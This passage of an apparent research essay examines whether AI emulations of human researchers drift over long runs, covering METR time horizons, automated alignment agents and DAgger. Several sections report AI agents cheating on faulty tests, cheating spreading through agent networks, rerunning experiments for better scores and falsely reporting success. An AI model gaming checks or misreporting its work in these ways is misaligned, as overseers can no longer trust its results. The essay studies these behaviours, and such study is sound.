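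Many agents still cheated when the earlier cheat they saw was marked as rejected. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, and 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected code still cheated. Vaid thinks an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that even a rejected one gives the agent a working method it might not have thought of.

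The habit could also spread to new work. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on 70% of second problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who had seen no cheat, even though the second problem came with an empty record. When a new agent started the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. This is mildly encouraging for an emulation that works in separate sessions, but those notes came from a different problem, and an emulation usually reads notes on the problem it is working on.

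Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, similar to the proposed teams of hundreds of virtual researchers. Each network had one planted cheater, and each agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, even though nothing marked the cheats as accepted. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%.

These effects are not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

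The equivalent in research would be a gradual loss of standards. Suppose the mathematician in the colouring example never called a theorem proved until she had checked every case. If her emulation once logged a theorem as proved after checking only networks of up to nine points, later sessions might treat that as the normal standard. The emulation would then be less like her, even if all its theorems were true.

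### From short tasks to research notes

Almost all of these tasks have right answers, and most consist of steps that take a model seconds. Research errors can stay hidden for much longer, which gives them more time to affect later work. But an emulation can run experiments and use proof checkers, while a model in the running-sum task received no feedback.

None of the models was imitating a particular person, so the experiments measured accuracy and rule-following, and they provide little evidence about how closely an emulation would resemble the original researcher. She also reread her own mistakes, and nobody knows how much they misled her. An emulation that ignored its earlier errors would be more accurate than one that repeated them, but it might be less like her if she was stubborn about her first ideas. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* cites earlier work in which larger models'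 personalities shifted more over long conversations. If that holds for emulations, a more capable model could make fewer mistakes while its personality drifted further from the original's.

If reasoning models succeed because of reinforcement learning, training one further to emulate a person by continuing their logs might weaken that effect, because such training rewards a model for continuing the text in front of it. If they succeed because they think about each turn afresh, an emulation would need the material to do the same. In the running-sum task, the dictionary and all the earlier words were still in the prompt, so a model could work out the total without relying on its previous answers.

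An emulation often has only the conclusion. In the colouring example, the emulation in its third session might never question the splitting theorem, however long it reasoned about extending it.

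## Do successful long research runs show that the problem is solved?

Successful long runs don't show that the problem is solved. AI systems now complete long pieces of research successfully, but in the clearest cases something outside the model checked the results, and nobody compared the work with what a particular researcher would have done. These runs are good evidence that errors don't have to build up until a project fails, but almost no evidence of how faithfully a model emulates a researcher.

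### Long runs that worked

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. (In imitation learning, the horizon is a number of steps instead.) On METR's original tasks, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since added much longer tasks, and they report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

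The length of a time horizon in hours depends on how fast the people METR timed worked. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 10-hour horizon could become anything from about 4 to 23 hours. Such an error hardly changed the doubling time.

A model that succeeds half the time is much more useful if something can detect its failures. Suppose a project has ten tasks, each building on the one before, and the model has an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt. Without checks, the chance of getting all ten right is about one in a thousand. With a reliable check after each task and a new attempt after each failure, the project takes about 20 attempts on average.

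A proof from November 2026 shows how much a long run can achieve when its work is checked. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open for more than 15 years, implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) worked on it with a research system that used copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof during the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. PSI's staff then gave the system related problems, and it improved the result twice while working on them.

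Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, blogged in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) trusts the new proof because it has a Lean certificate and human experts have gone through it and understood it. He does not know how much PSI's system contributed and how much the model did.

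Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, the agents that outdid 28 experienced people at repairing faults in AI models, come closest to an emulation in how they use notes. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the design. Four agents first survey the literature on one fault, such as a model's habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then try to remove the fault from a small model. In each round, an agent reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, picks a method, writes it up before seeing any result, and trains the small model for about half an hour. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on benchmarks whose test questions the agent never sees.

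Each round is a new session, and the agent's only record of earlier rounds is a memory file of what it tried and how each attempt scored. It can still keep working this way for up to 48 hours.

Scores rose for all ten faults. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which people had proposed methods, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human proposal. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the people could not revise their proposals after seeing a result, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. In a longer test, teams of twelve agents worked for a week on each of two much larger models and reduced all ten faults together.

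### What the checks leave out

The scores in the memory file in Chen and colleagues' study come from outside the agent, which is an important difference from the log in the colouring example. A similar check would have helped the emulated mathematician, because Lean would have rejected the splitting theorem until someone either proved that four colours are enough or listed that claim as an assumption.

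But Lean would also accept a theorem the mathematician would never have bothered to prove. Checking a result removes errors without showing that she would have asked the same question, used the same method or stopped at the same point.

In PSI's run, people chose the conjecture and the problems that followed, and the system came up with the method. Guy Blanc and three colleagues, who had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August 2026, would have been natural people to emulate on this problem. They called the way the proof brings earlier ideas together "rather magical", so it is probably not the proof they were about to write. This doesn't make the mathematics any worse, but a system meant to work as they do might have failed by producing it.

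Chen and colleagues' agents also show how a score can hide a difference in working habits. The agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, they trained the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance. Only one rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, so the cheating did not affect the reported results. Still, knowing when to stop repeating an experiment is part of how a researcher works, and an emulation of a scrupulous researcher should not need a monitor to catch it rerunning experiments for a better score.

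The agents' choice of methods suggests where an emulation might drift. For the habit of agreeing with users, 98% of the methods trained the small model on its own better answers, following an approach from the literature. For power-seeking, 95% used a single family of training methods. The agents were not imitating anyone, so this convergence was not an error, but it suggests that a strong model without other guidance follows the dominant literature. An emulation that drifted from the original researcher might well do the same. That could improve its results while removing the traits that made the researcher worth emulating.

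Thirty of the runs started from an idea written by a human researcher. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it if another mechanism clearly worked better. These runs scored about the same as runs without a human idea. The comparison used only scores, so a run could count as a success even if the agents had dropped everything the researcher suggested. It would be interesting to show those researchers the first results and ask what they would have tried next.

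### Research without a reliable check

Models do worse on some tasks that people have to judge. Newsroom America describes two such tests by METR. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Later models may do better, but for now successful long runs are a poor guide to how models do on work that people have to judge, which is where an emulation would be most useful.

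People may also fail to notice when such work goes wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that are not trying to sabotage anything and whose job is to establish whether the next AI system is safe. Some of the agents' work consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. These tasks include deciding what an experiment implies about a future system and choosing which research directions deserve time and money.

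A single result may then contain an error that reviewers miss. But even if every result is right within its stated uncertainty, the overall conclusion can be badly wrong when the results share assumptions and are treated as independent. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for AI agents than for people, because the agents share weights and training data.

For copies of a single emulation, it would be worse still. Suppose n copies each estimate how likely a conjecture is to be true, and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. If the errors are equally large, the average is only as accurate as the average of

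$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With a hundred copies and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. A team of a hundred virtual researchers who agreed with one another would be worth roughly two independent opinions, however long each had worked.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some AI mistakes are also unlike any a person would make. Their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

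A faithful emulation would have an advantage on both counts. Pure imitation doesn't reward a model for pleasing reviewers, and the emulation would make the same mistakes as the original researcher, which her colleagues know how to look for. It would lose this advantage as it became less like her, so fidelity also matters for correctness when the results can't be checked.

The evidence for this part of the argument is limited. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But both models are now several releases old, and nobody deliberately gives researchers impossible tasks. Science also tends to correct its mistakes eventually, as when physicists gave up the aether, the medium they thought light travelled through. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but think alignment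 cannot rely on it, because people might discover a mistaken safety assessment only after deploying a dangerous system. An emulated mathematician is in a better position because others can check its proofs, though not its choice of what to prove.

### Allowing for the original's own variation

The original researcher would not repeat her own steps exactly if she started a project again. A fair measure of fidelity therefore compares how much the emulation's next step differs from hers, given the same notes, with how much her own next step varies between two attempts.

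Counting how often an emulation disagrees with the researcher can be misleading. Suppose that after reading certain notes, she would look for a counterexample 60% of the time and attempt a proof 40% of the time. Two of her own attempts would then differ 48% of the time, while an emulation that always looks for a counterexample would differ from her only 40% of the time. By this count, the emulation matches her better than a second attempt of her own would, even though it would never attempt the proof.

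The solution is to allow for the emulation's variation as well. Let p(a) be the chance that she takes step a after reading the notes, and q(a) the chance that the emulation does. Let D be the chance that two attempts differ, with subscripts for who makes them (o for the original, e for the emulation). Then

$$G = 2D_{eo}-D_{oo}-D_{ee}=\sum_a \bigl(p(a)-q(a)\bigr)^2.$$

For the emulation that always looks for a counterexample, G is 0.80 − 0.48 − 0 = 0.32. For one that divides its choices 60 to 40, as she does, G is 0.96 − 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If G rises as the notes get longer, the emulation's decisions are becoming less like hers.

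G can also stay at zero while a project goes somewhere the original researcher would never have taken it, because she might make the same choices as the emulation if she had only its summary to work from. To detect this, someone would have to compare whole runs, including two by the original researcher from the same starting point.

Whole runs are also hard to compare because even two runs by the same researcher diverge. Suppose that at each step, two of her runs have a 2% chance of diverging permanently, while one of her runs and one of the emulation's have a 3% chance.

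| Steps | Two runs by the original have parted | Original and emulation have parted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 78% |
| 200 | 98% | 99.8% |

The difference is about 15 percentage points after 50 steps and less than 2 after 200. So in a long run, we learn almost nothing from checking whether the two logs have diverged. By then the size of the divergence matters, but there is no agreed scale for measuring the distance between two courses of research.

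### Why a widening gap is hard to detect

Even the step-by-step comparison would take a lot of the original's time. Suppose the emulation disagrees with her on 10% of early steps and 15% of late ones. To detect this rise 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an experimenter would need about 680 answers from her for each group of steps. If each answer took half an hour of reading and thought, she would need 17 weeks of full-time work to finish them. Those answers would provide only the simple count of disagreements, and estimating G would also require her to answer some of the questions twice.

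The mathematician would remember her first answer, though, and by the time she forgot it she would have learned new things. The emulation can repeat a step a thousand times from identical notes, but she can't return to what she knew the first time. An experimenter might instead search her old notebooks for times when she faced nearly the same decision twice. This would work only if she had kept notebooks and the experimenter was willing to treat the two decisions as the same.

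An automatic measure of similarity can rise while the imitation gets worse. Gu and colleagues trained one model on the work of many researchers, with a short profile to identify each. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this raised the word-overlap score with the researchers' real text from 23 to 27, but similarity in meaning, which another model rated, fell from 3.41 to 2.99 out of 5.

### What the careers of 217 researchers can test

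Gu and colleagues' benchmark is the largest test so far of whether a model can emulate real researchers in their new work. It uses 3,422 papers, and the test papers are typically about two years newer than those in the record. The team took the background, motivation, approach and solution from each paper's introduction, so the benchmark covers how a researcher frames a problem as well as how they solve it. One measure is whether the model avoids approaches the researcher has criticised.

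The models did poorly when the topic changed. When GPT-5.1 received the same researcher's other papers on the new topic instead of the older papers, graders judged 26% of its answers to be simple imitation, down from 51%. Most of the rest were failed attempts at the researcher's way of thinking, and successes rose only from 2% to 4%. This suggests that an emulation may lose fidelity as its work moves away from the topics in its record, even if it never makes a mistake. The newer papers were closer in time as well as in topic, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

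But in each test, the model produces just one new introduction, based on real papers. It never reads its own earlier answers, so the benchmark cannot show whether the gap widens over a run. Introductions also leave out most of the decisions in a long project, such as when to give up on a lemma.

The benchmark's scores are also difficult to interpret because it has no second attempt by the same researcher for comparison. GPT-5.1 scored 3.62 out of 5 for similarity when it had the researcher's older papers, and only 3.99 even with the researcher's actual reasoning in the prompt. These scores would be about as high as we could expect if a researcher who rewrote the introduction from scratch would score 3.7 against her first version, but far too low if she would score 4.8. The graders also did not agree closely with one another, scoring 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

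### An original who keeps learning

Even a better test would have to compare the emulation with the real researcher, who changes over time. Aaronson posed his conjecture in 2009 and now says he is no longer an expert on it. An emulation that learned from his papers of that time might have kept working on the problem long after he had turned to other things.

Steven Byrnes argues that imitation cannot reproduce this kind of change. An imitator with fixed weights has to match the outcome of a great many small changes in a person's brain without being able to make similar changes in itself.

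The commenter who thought that written notes could make up for this was thinking of notes such as where to look first the next time a certain bug appears. Byrnes's answer, the thought experiment about a model that meets linear algebra only in textbooks, relies on the fact that a language model produces each word in one pass through a fixed number of layers, each building on the one before. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication. If all these ideas are new, Byrnes argues, it runs out of layers before it gets to eigenvectors.

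He thinks writing notes does not help the model, because the next pass starts again from the text, and the notes are just more pages of a textbook it cannot understand. He thinks the model would fail even with the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing the matrix. A human student can understand her notes when she rereads them because her brain has changed by then. If she could send them back to herself before the course began, they would not be much use.

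The commenter was not persuaded. He argued that once a model has worked something out, it can put the insight into words, and later passes can start from those words instead of the raw material. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that suit how it reads, and to try a different one when one fails. He also thought that much research needs few new concepts, because pretraining has already supplied most of them. Byrnes maintained that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass.

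The long runs support the commenter's view that notes can carry progress in practice. Chen and colleagues' agents improved for many hours with only written records connecting their sessions. In one test, five agents who could read one another's results closed 23.3% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 17.1% for five who could not, although each figure comes from a single run. But the records described training methods and scores, concepts the model's own training had already covered. PSI's proof also builds on existing ideas from several mathematicians. Neither case tests notes that contain a chain of concepts training never covered, which is the situation Byrnes had in mind.

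Even if the commenter is right that the emulation learns, it may not learn as the original does. After a failed week, the mathematician might have a lasting distrust of small cases, while the emulation writes down "check beyond nine points" and follows the note when it happens to reread it. Another commenter suggested training the model's weights on what it has found out. Byrnes replied that the learning would then come from the training program and not from imitation. That is no objection if the aim is a capable researcher, but it is a problem for an emulation, because the training program would determine how each new result changes it, rather than the original's habits of mind.

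### Drift from a living person

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth considers an upload, a digital copy of a person's brain that at first shares all of her aims. He expects even a perfect copy to drift from her state of mind unless someone takes measures to prevent it, and thinks it would have to keep studying her to continue understanding her goals. He suspects that under most conditions the close match would eventually decay, leaving a copy that cares about her at least a little. He gives no model or data to support this, and he is mainly concerned with goals, not research decisions.

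By the measure described above, though, a perfect upload loses no fidelity. Its run is a second attempt by the original. Its divergence from the living woman comes from their different experiences since the copying rather than from imitation errors.

An emulation could therefore aim to match either the person the original would have become by doing this work or the person she is now. Wyeth's remedy keeps it close to the person she is now. Suppose the mathematician taught for the length of the three sessions and never thought about networks. If the emulation studies her, it will learn what she currently cares about, but she cannot show it what three weeks with those networks would have taught her. She could catch up by reading the log, but she might pick up its mistakes.

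Wyeth also proposes training the imitator to predict a person's actions with the help of brain recordings that become more and more out of date as training goes on. This would give it practice at predicting someone who has changed since the last recording, though probably much less than she would over a career. He adds that running an emulation safely for a long time would require a good theory of how learning systems generalise while they keep learning.

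None of this is possible if the original researcher is dead. The second target then no longer exists, and the first can only be guessed from the record she left.

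## Could the original correct the emulation step by step?

In DAgger, the original reads the emulation's log and says what she would have done. Errors then provably grow only in proportion to the length of a run, provided that she could easily repair any single mistake. But the method needs thousands of answers, and it assumes that people can say what they would have done in a situation they did not get into themselves.

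### The DAgger algorithm

In Ross and colleagues' published version of DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), π* is the expert's policy and π̂ᵢ is the learner's policy in round i.

1. Start with an empty set of answers, D, and any first policy for the learner.
2. In round i, let the expert make each decision with probability β and the learner make it otherwise.
3. Do one or more runs of T steps in this way and keep every state they reach.
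4. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those states.
5. Add the answers to D, keeping all the earlier ones.
6. Train the learner's next policy on the whole of D, then go back to line 2.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that does best on a separate test.

In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. The first round is ordinary behaviour cloning, and the learner makes every decision from the second round on.

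The first round trains the emulation on the original's papers and notebooks. The emulation then works on a problem alone. The original reads its log up to a chosen entry, without reading further, and writes the step she would take next. Her answer goes into the training set, but the log stays as it was. In the colouring example, she might read the start of the third session and write "check whether four colours really are enough". After retraining on all her answers, the emulation does another run and gets into different situations, and she writes the steps she would take in those.

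### Why the error grows only linearly

The recoverability bound requires a learner that rarely disagrees with the expert in the states the learner itself reaches, but retraining the learner changes which states it reaches. Ross and colleagues address this with a result from online learning, the study of predictors that face a new test in every round.

Let ℓ with subscript i measure how often a policy disagrees with the expert in the states from round i. When the learner makes all the decisions, a no-regret method guarantees that

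$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_N,$$

where γ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The left side is the average disagreement of each version of the learner in its own states. The minimum on the right, which Ross and colleagues call ε with subscript N, is the disagreement of the best single policy that anyone could pick afterwards, with all the answers in hand.

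A new version may do badly because it reaches states that no earlier answer covers. But the expert's answers about those states then join the training set, so the same surprise cannot go on costing the learner round after round. At least one version does no worse than the average, and for that version

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1),$$

once the number of rounds is of order uT, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here J is again a cost, and u is the most that one wrong step can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

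With 200 steps, u = 5 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is about 10 plus a constant. The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning with the same error rate is 400, which is too high to be a limit on a run of 200 steps. But the theorem requires a number of rounds on the order of uT, which is 1,000 here, and Ross and colleagues used 20 in their own experiments. The theorem also assumes unlimited runs in every round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds in the proof grows with the square of uT, although Ross and colleagues expect a finer analysis to reduce it. The proof also assumes a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which simple linear models have but large neural networks do not. The theorem therefore explains why DAgger should help, but it gives no assurance about an emulation that retrains 20 times.

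The bound also compares the learner with the best policy on the states that the learner happened to visit. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) shows how this can go wrong with a learner that makes three moves and can only go left every time or right every time. The expert always starts by choosing left. This works three times in four, and the expert then goes left twice more. Otherwise it slips onto the right-hand branch and goes right twice. The learner copies whichever direction is more common in its data.

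Going left every time is the better policy, averaging half a disagreement per run, compared with one for going right every time. But if the learner starts from a single demonstration that is one of the slips (left, right, right), it goes right. In every later round, the expert says "left" about the first move and "right" about the other two, so right stays in the majority no matter how many corrections are added. More demonstrations would have fixed this.

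A language model can tell the start of a project from the middle, so it should not make this exact mistake. But the data would still be imbalanced. If the emulation starts work on a theorem that the mathematician would never have attempted, she says so in one answer, and her other 199 answers are about how to continue a project she would not be doing.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task. In Super Tux Kart, a person showed a simple linear controller how to steer a kart round a track that floats in space. When the controller trained only on the person's laps, adding more did not improve it, since the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

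In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future. A learner that only copied the planner often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped from some distance away and so left no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger put Mario in that position and recorded the action the planner chose. The learner then travelled about 2,980 units on average, on stages about 4,250 units long.

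It did slightly better, at 3,030, when the planner still made some of the decisions in the early rounds, with a probability that halved each round. Ross and colleagues suspect that the simplest version collected too much data from Mario standing in the same spot. An early emulation might stall in a similar way, and the original could avoid giving many nearly identical answers by taking a few steps for it.

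The handwriting task is the closest of the three to rereading notes. The program reads a word letter by letter and uses its guess for the previous letter as a clue. It got 82% of letters right without the clue, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when it trained with its own guesses through DAgger. The gain is real but small, and it required no new labels, because the right letter is the same whatever the program guessed before it. A mathematician's correct next step, however, depends heavily on what is already in the log.

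### DAgger with language models

Later experiments applied the idea to language models, with a stronger model as the expert. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, small models learned to fix real software bugs from a larger coding model, which supplied the action it would take at each turn. On a standard test, a 4-billion-parameter model fixed 27.3% of the bugs after DAgger and 22.9% after behaviour cloning. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%.

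The same study also measured fidelity, which is less common, by letting the smaller model work alone and comparing its next-word probabilities with the expert's in the situations it reached. Under behaviour cloning, the gap narrowed at first and then widened as training went on. Under DAgger it stayed narrow, and by the end it was about 20% smaller. This is the best available sign that training the smaller model on the expert's answers in situations it reaches itself keeps it closer to the expert in those situations, though the expert was another language model of a similar kind.

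Lauffer and colleagues used a variant in which the expert takes over partway through a run and finishes it. Training on 961 such runs and 961 full expert runs gave a 39% success rate, compared with 36% for 3,000 full expert runs. Adding more expert runs raised the rate to 40%, but the rate fell to 31.8% when the model also trained on the steps it had taken before the expert took over. Developers of an emulation should likewise train it on the original's answers and use the emulation's own entries only as context.

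This variant lacks DAgger's guarantee. It also kept only runs that passed the software's tests, and new mathematics has no such tests. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could fill the same role, but they did not try this.

According to *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025), DAgger does not suit such agents directly, because many steps can be judged right or wrong only much later and because the teacher can be mistaken. Both objections are sound if the aim is correct work, but they are much weaker if the aim is fidelity, since the original only has to say what she would do and the emulation should reproduce her mistakes too.

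### What can her answers add to her records?

The original's corrections can help mainly by teaching the emulation not to treat its own entries as evidence, which cures auto-suggestive delusions. Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner trained in the situations it reaches itself will in the long run match an expert who knows a hidden fact, if the fact stays the same throughout the run, the history eventually reveals it, and early mistakes are recoverable.

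The question of whether four colours are enough for a family of networks meets the first two conditions, at least if someone keeps testing larger networks. The late hour that made the mathematician stop at nine points doesn't meet them, because it affected one decision and left no trace in the log. The emulation can't learn to take it into account, however many answers it receives.

Asking the original for corrections does not always beat good training on recordings. Foster and colleagues proved that it brings no general improvement when the model can represent the expert exactly. Laskey and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 100 small grid worlds with a perfect expert. Corrections were clearly better than demonstrations for a simple linear learner that could not represent the expert, but the two worked equally well for a flexible learner that could. A human researcher's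 emulation probably cannot represent her exactly, so her corrections should be worth having.

Foster and colleagues also construct a case where asking the expert helps a lot even in runs of two steps. The expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern that takes a huge number of recordings to learn. The second move is simple and makes up for any first move. A learner that can ask doesn't try to learn the first move, learns the second, and soon scores as well as the expert.

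A mathematician's choice of which example to try first may be a bit like this, while the sensible follow-up to each example may be much easier to learn. An emulation that learned only the follow-ups could do work as good as hers, but it still would not choose her examples, so it would have become more correct without becoming more faithful to her.

### What would 4,000 answers cost?

Suppose a run has 200 steps, training takes 20 rounds of one run each, and the original needs ten minutes for each answer. She would have to give 4,000 answers, which would take about 667 hours, or about 17 forty-hour weeks. By comparison, driving the kart required five decisions a second, so 20 laps of about 1,000 decisions each took little more than an hour.

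Ten minutes is also optimistic for someone who has to understand a log she did not write. If she needs an hour of reading before each answer, the total is more than two years.

| Reading before answering | Answers per reading | Total hours | Forty-hour weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Included in the ten minutes | 1 | 667 | 17 |
| One hour | 1 | 4,667 | 117 |
| One hour | 5 | 1,467 | 37 |

The last row assumes that after reading a log, she writes the next five steps herself. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tested this kind of saving on language models. When a teacher model takes over a run, it must first process the whole history, but it can reuse most of that work for the steps that follow. On command-line tasks, letting the teacher take three steps instead of one cost 11% more and raised the student's score by almost 8 percentage points. Letting it continue to the end cost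 even more and made no clear difference.

The study covered a single round of corrections, and the effort a model needs for reading may be a poor guide to what a person needs. Coverage is also reduced, since only 800 of the 4,000 answers in the last row are about situations that the emulation reached alone. The others follow steps she took herself, although they do show how she would get out of trouble.

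Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, go in the opposite direction. Their method asks about one randomly chosen step in each run and retrains before the next run. If J is the expected score and Π the set of candidate policies, then after N answers, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;uH\,\frac{\log|\Pi|+2\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

Suppose each disagreement with the original loses the emulation one point, so that u is 1. With 200 steps, 4,000 answers, a thousand candidates and δ = 0.05, the emulation would disagree with her less than once per run on average. But this assumes that she always does the same thing in the same situation and that one of the candidates matches her exactly. If the candidates are all the settings of a million 16-bit numbers, the upper limit is over half a million disagreements per run, which is uninformative because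 a run has only 200 steps.

Li and Zhang also show that asking has the better guarantee if an answer takes much less than R/u times the effort of one recorded step of the expert's own work, where R is the highest possible score for a run. If each of 200 steps can earn a point and u is 5, R/u is 40. If only the final theorem counts and one mistake can ruin it, R/u is 1 and asking has no advantage. In simulations of four walking and running robots, their method matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many expert decisions.

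Li and Zhang assume that an answer takes at least as much effort as a recorded step. In research it could take less, because the original can name an experiment in ten minutes without spending a day on it. But their method asks one question per run, so she has to read a new log for every answer. This makes the best use of each answer, though for a human researcher the reading is probably more work than the answering. Asking her about several steps in a row would make the best use of that reading.

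The emulation takes steps faster than the original can correct them. Suppose she spends ten minutes on a step and the emulation, running 50 times faster, spends 12 seconds. It would finish a 200-step run in 40 minutes, but she would need more than 33 hours to comment on every step. In a forty-hour week, it could take 12,000 steps while she commented on 240, or 2%. She can therefore correct every step only during training, when the emulation spends most of its time waiting for her.

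She could have done 20 runs of research at her own pace in those 17 weeks. The trained emulation would need about 13 hours to do the same amount, so if the training worked, it could quickly make up for the research she missed. But the more work the emulation does, the further that work gets from the logs she commented on.

### Can people say what they would have done?

The best evidence comes from a small study by Laskey and colleagues, in which ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then continued the teaching in two ways. In one, they gave 40 more demonstrations. In the other, they watched videos of 40 of the robot's attempts, in two rounds, and used a mouse to mark what it should have done at each moment. Robots that learned from demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and those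 that learned from corrections succeeded about 40% of the time.

Part of the reason was that the robot's mistakes left it in awkward positions, and the moves needed to get out of them were hard to learn. But the corrections were also unreliable. Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to operate the robot and then mark on the recordings the commands they had just given. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for moving the arm in and out. So the students could not reliably reproduce their own decisions, even in situations they had created themselves. Someone marking a video has to imagine what each command would do, without the immediate feedback they get when operating the robot.

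Writing the next step in a log is a more natural task than drawing arrows on a video, and a researcher has minutes to think. People have also corrected machines successfully, as they did with the kart. But the mathematician would share the students' main handicap, which is not seeing the results of her corrections. She might write "look for a network that needs five colours" and never see what the search turned up. In her own work, an hour of fruitless searching would have changed her next decision.

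Nobody appears to have run a similar test with researchers, though it would be fairly easy. An experimenter could show the mathematician pages from an old project whose details she has forgotten, ask for her next step, and compare it with what she did at the time. If her answers often differed from what she did, the emulation would learn from 4,000 such answers how she comments on research, which may differ from how she does research.

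### Whose notes is she reading?

DAgger treats the expert's action as a function of the state, which for an emulation is the log. But the original's decisions also depended on what she remembered about her work, such as which proofs she had checked twice and which claims were guesses. She has no such memories of a log that the emulation wrote, so how she would continue it depends on what she assumes about its author.

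An experimenter could ask her to treat the log as her own. In the colouring example, she would see the splitting theorem listed as proved and extend it, as the emulation did. Training on that answer would reinforce the emulation's habit of trusting its summaries. Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires an expert who knows the hidden facts, but she knows no more than the emulation about whether anyone checked the lemma.

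Alternatively, the experimenter could remind her that the emulation wrote the log. She might then open the proof, notice that it assumes four colours are enough, and write "check this first". The emulation would learn to recheck its own conclusions, probably more often than she rechecks hers. Copying her trust in her own notes without the care that justified it would be a mistake, so the reminder seems the better choice, even though it appears to reduce fidelity. Each answer would also take longer, because she has to do some checking first.

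In Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, the expert model received the earlier steps in its own format, with no hint that another model had taken them. A person correcting their own emulation would almost certainly know that they hadn't taken the earlier steps themselves.

She may also come to accept what she reads. After forty entries that build on the splitting theorem, extending it may look like the obvious next step, even to someone who would never have started on it. Tiredness would probably add to this, because agreeing with the log's apparent direction takes less effort than questioning it. In Laskey and colleagues' grid worlds, learners coped with an expert whose answers were random 30% of the time, as long as they had more data. More data averages out random errors, but it would not remove a consistent bias towards agreeing with the log. That bias would also make the emulation look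 more faithful the more its log had influenced her. The robot study took about two hours per person, so it doesn't show what happens after several months.

She also changes over those months. If by the end she would decide 10% of steps differently than at the start, and the change was gradual, she would no longer give about 200 of her 4,000 answers. The proof assumes an expert with a fixed policy, and DAgger gives old and new answers equal weight. Putting a date on each answer might let the model learn the change instead of averaging over it.

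Some of the change would come from reading the logs. Suppose the emulation's third run finds a ten-point network that needs five colours, and its twelfth run, which starts afresh, has not found it. When the original corrects the twelfth run, she remembers the network and writes "four colours are not enough". Training on that answer would teach the emulation to state a result that nothing in its log supports. Giving each run a different problem would reduce this risk, as would asking her only for the next action, not a conclusion.

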